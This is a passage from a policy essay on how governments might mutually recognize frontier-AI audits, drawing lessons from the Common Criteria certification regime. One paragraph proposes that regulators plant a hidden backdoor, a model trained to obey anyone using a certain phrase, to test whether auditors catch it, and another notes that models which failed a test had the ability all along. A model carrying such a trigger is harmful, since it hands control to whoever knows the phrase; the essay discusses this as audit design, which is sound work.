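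Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects a race to the bottom under Anthropic's draft. He thinks evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" because they could certify themselves, Hashim reports.

Because there are so few developers, each client matters more to an AI auditor than to a Common Criteria laboratory. About five companies would fall into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so an auditor that loses one of them loses a fifth of that market. A Common Criteria laboratory can look for clients among the vendors of hundreds of products a year. The small number of developers would also let a regulator read every report closely, which no certification body can do for hundreds of products.

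Lawmakers have also tried to address the conflict of interest in advance. The July FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from tying the compliance auditor's payment to the result, and would forbid either from having a financial interest in the other. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The GAO would report to Congress each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

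This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, if the regulator is willing to revoke a licence. The Cambridge critics of the Common Criteria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost one. The bill also does not stop a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. That is a stronger remedy, but nobody can carry out those audits yet.

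AI makes auditors' leniency easier to measure, because a regulator could plant a flaw in a model and check which auditors report it. For example, the regulator could have a model trained to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase. The test would measure auditors' skill as well as their honesty, so the regulator would need to compare auditors of similar ability under different payment arrangements.

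### A low common level

CCRA members apparently lowered their general limit to EAL2 because of doubts about comparability, and those doubts apply to AI as well. Any competent institute can put the same questions to a model with the same settings and score the answers by the same rules, but an expert who spends two months trying to trick the model relies on intuition that another expert may not share.

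Governments will therefore find it easiest to recognize automated tests run through a model's ordinary interface, and the network's first guidance is largely about making such tests comparable. These tests correspond roughly to part of an AAL-1 audit. An auditor at that level might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That result would be useful, but it could not rule out that a skilled attacker would get more out of the model or that the company had withheld something.

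Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary for verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Governments that distrust each other need the deepest audits, but even friendly governments have struggled to accept such audits from one another.

The best counterexample is SOG-IS, a European agreement whose members were able to keep recognizing each other's high-assurance certificates because they started with four certifiers and one type of product. The same approach could suit frontier AI because there are few models and few institutes able to test them.

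Governments could also test models together. If experts from Britain, Japan and Canada examine a model as one team, none of the three governments has to trust a report from abroad. Joint testing would be impractical for the hundreds of products certified under the Common Criteria each year, but it might be practical for a dozen frontier models. The network's members have already had some practice through joint exercises.

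### Security exemptions

Under the CCRA, a government can reject a foreign certificate for a product that will protect classified information. With AI, governments will probably also keep some tests secret. The US vetting process concerns national security risks, and its framework is confidential. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency in evaluations but would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers remove material from public reports to protect national security.

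This secrecy is justified because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one. But a government asked to recognize the result would have to accept it without seeing the questions. The Common Criteria requires less trust because foreign governments can at least read the Security Target and the certification report.

Countries might overcome this reluctance when they face a shared danger. A model that helps someone start a pandemic threatens every country, and allied intelligence services already exchange secrets, so they may well share test results too. Such an exchange would make the public safer, but it would not give developers a certificate they could use in several markets, and outsiders could not confirm that it existed.

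### Regional splits

Suppose Halden's assistant uses a model whose developer has passed an audit under a future US law, and Halden then offers the assistant to a German ministry. If the European rules require different evidence, the developer needs another assessment. The H40 needed two evaluations for the same reason, although both countries were in the CCRA.

The US proposals could also repeat the CCRA's dispute over private certifiers. Government employees would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act, while private organizations licensed by the government would do it under the FRONTIER Act. A foreign government might accept results from the government employees but still want to inspect the private organizations. China's absence from the network makes an even deeper split likely, because its institutes are not helping to make testing methods comparable.

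The main counterargument is that the same few companies sell much the same models almost everywhere, so they would all benefit from a single set of tests and could lobby for it together. Such lobbying might work better for AI than for security products, where hundreds of vendors have different interests. However, Cisco and Apple also sell similar products around the world, and the United States still required its own approved profiles.

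### Results that outlive the model

An AAL-2 audit takes months, so one that started the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September might not have finished before its successor came out in November.

Smaller changes are harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues write that models have changed while evaluators were testing them, which invalidated earlier results. Some providers have also switched to compressed or weaker models when their computers were overloaded, without telling anyone. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

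But AI developers have an advantage over Halden. When Halden fixes the H40, each customer has to install the new firmware, and some never do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update every customer at once, or withdraw a bad version the same day. It could also run an agreed set of automated tests on every new version before release and send the results to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An early tool, stampr-AI, already checks from outside for changes in a model's "fingerprint".

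These advantages do not extend to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot update or recall the copies. Automated tests repeat only the automated part of an audit, and someone still has to decide which changes matter. The EU's Code has criteria for when a model is "similarly safe" to another, and the July FRONTIER Act would give the regulator 180 days to define a "substantial modification". The Common Criteria community was still working on the equivalent definition in December 2025, 21 years after its first common rules on the subject.

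AI developers could prove this prediction wrong more easily than any of the other six. They would have to let auditors verify which version is running, and users would have to be able to see when a result had lapsed. Certification bodies may also be moving toward checks after certification. The programme of the 2026 ICCC included a talk on how Canada monitors products after certifying them.

### Tests that age

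*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly an AI test can become outdated. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8 percent of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, but in 22 months the top reported score had risen most of the way to 100 percent.

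The collaborative profile for databases took 44 months. If an international community had started writing a profile around this exam in January 2025 and worked at the same speed, it would have been halfway through when Anthropic published its score. It would finish in September 2028, and laboratories would then need time to adopt the profile.

The exam measures knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but tests for dangerous abilities can become outdated in a similar way. Suppose a government treats a model as safe if it fails a set of hacking tasks. Once every leading model passes, the government knows only that all of them need a closer look, and it needs harder tasks to tell them apart. Evaluators may also find better ways to get a model to perform, and then discover that a model that failed the original test had the ability all along.

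Test makers can replace their questions much faster than governments can amend an agreement. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, has a refined version with 1,000 questions. But a replacement may not stay difficult for long. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on that version in October 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

An agreement could specify how to choose a test instead of naming one, for example by requiring a test on which no current model scores above a certain level. The smartcard laboratories' shared list of attacks already works somewhat like this. If AI institutes copy that arrangement, this prediction may well be wrong.

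### Whether governments should recognize AI tests early

The CCRA came 17 years after the Orange Book, and the AI institutes' network is only two years old. People who agree that governments should eventually recognize each other's AI tests can still disagree about whether to start now.

The argument for waiting is that agreements are hard to change, especially if amendments need unanimity, as they do in the CCRA. Companies that have paid for certificates also have a reason to resist stricter tests. And current methods are weak. Brundage and colleagues list several problems: benchmark questions have leaked into training data, test conditions differ from real use, and evaluators work for days or weeks with far less computing power than the developers. An agreement signed today could give those methods official status for a decade.

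A national law can have the same effect. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and it would override some state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding state rules should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

Supporters of early recognition reply that better methods need people, money and access, and that a recognized certificate would help bring these in. In January 2026 there were only a few specialized evaluators, and their access to models depended on the developers' goodwill. Consumer product testing grew into a large industry once there was enough demand, often because regulators required tests. If one audit counted in ten countries, developers would have more reason to pay for a thorough one and to give the auditor deeper access.

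Governments can also learn to test better by taking part in a recognition arrangement, while an institute that only reads foreign reports has less opportunity to learn. In the CCRA, new certification bodies go through shadow certification, and European smartcard laboratories developed their list of attacks while their governments were recognizing each other's certificates.

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think licensing can create demand for testing without fixing the methods in law. Fathom, an organization that advocates independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers who can keep improving their tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also prefers this to writing technical standards into law. The July text lists obsolete methods as a ground for revoking a licence. But verifiers with different methods may reach different verdicts on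 the same model, which would make their results harder for a foreign government to accept.

The Common Criteria offers some support to both sides. Smartcard testing improved under a recognition agreement, while the highest level of testing that members recognized for most other products fell. The smartcard laboratories had a narrow subject and could update their own methods. This history favours starting early with a small agreement on who may test, what records they must keep and how members can withdraw. The choice of tests would be left to a technical group that can change them in weeks.

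Governments could recognize each other's test evidence before they recognize each other's verdicts. Japan, for instance, could agree to accept Britain's test logs as accurate and then decide for itself whether the model was safe enough. It would have to trust the British institute to run the tests properly and record the results honestly, but it would not have to share Britain's view of how much risk is acceptable. If the tests later proved too weak, Japan could change its conclusion without waiting for every other member to agree.
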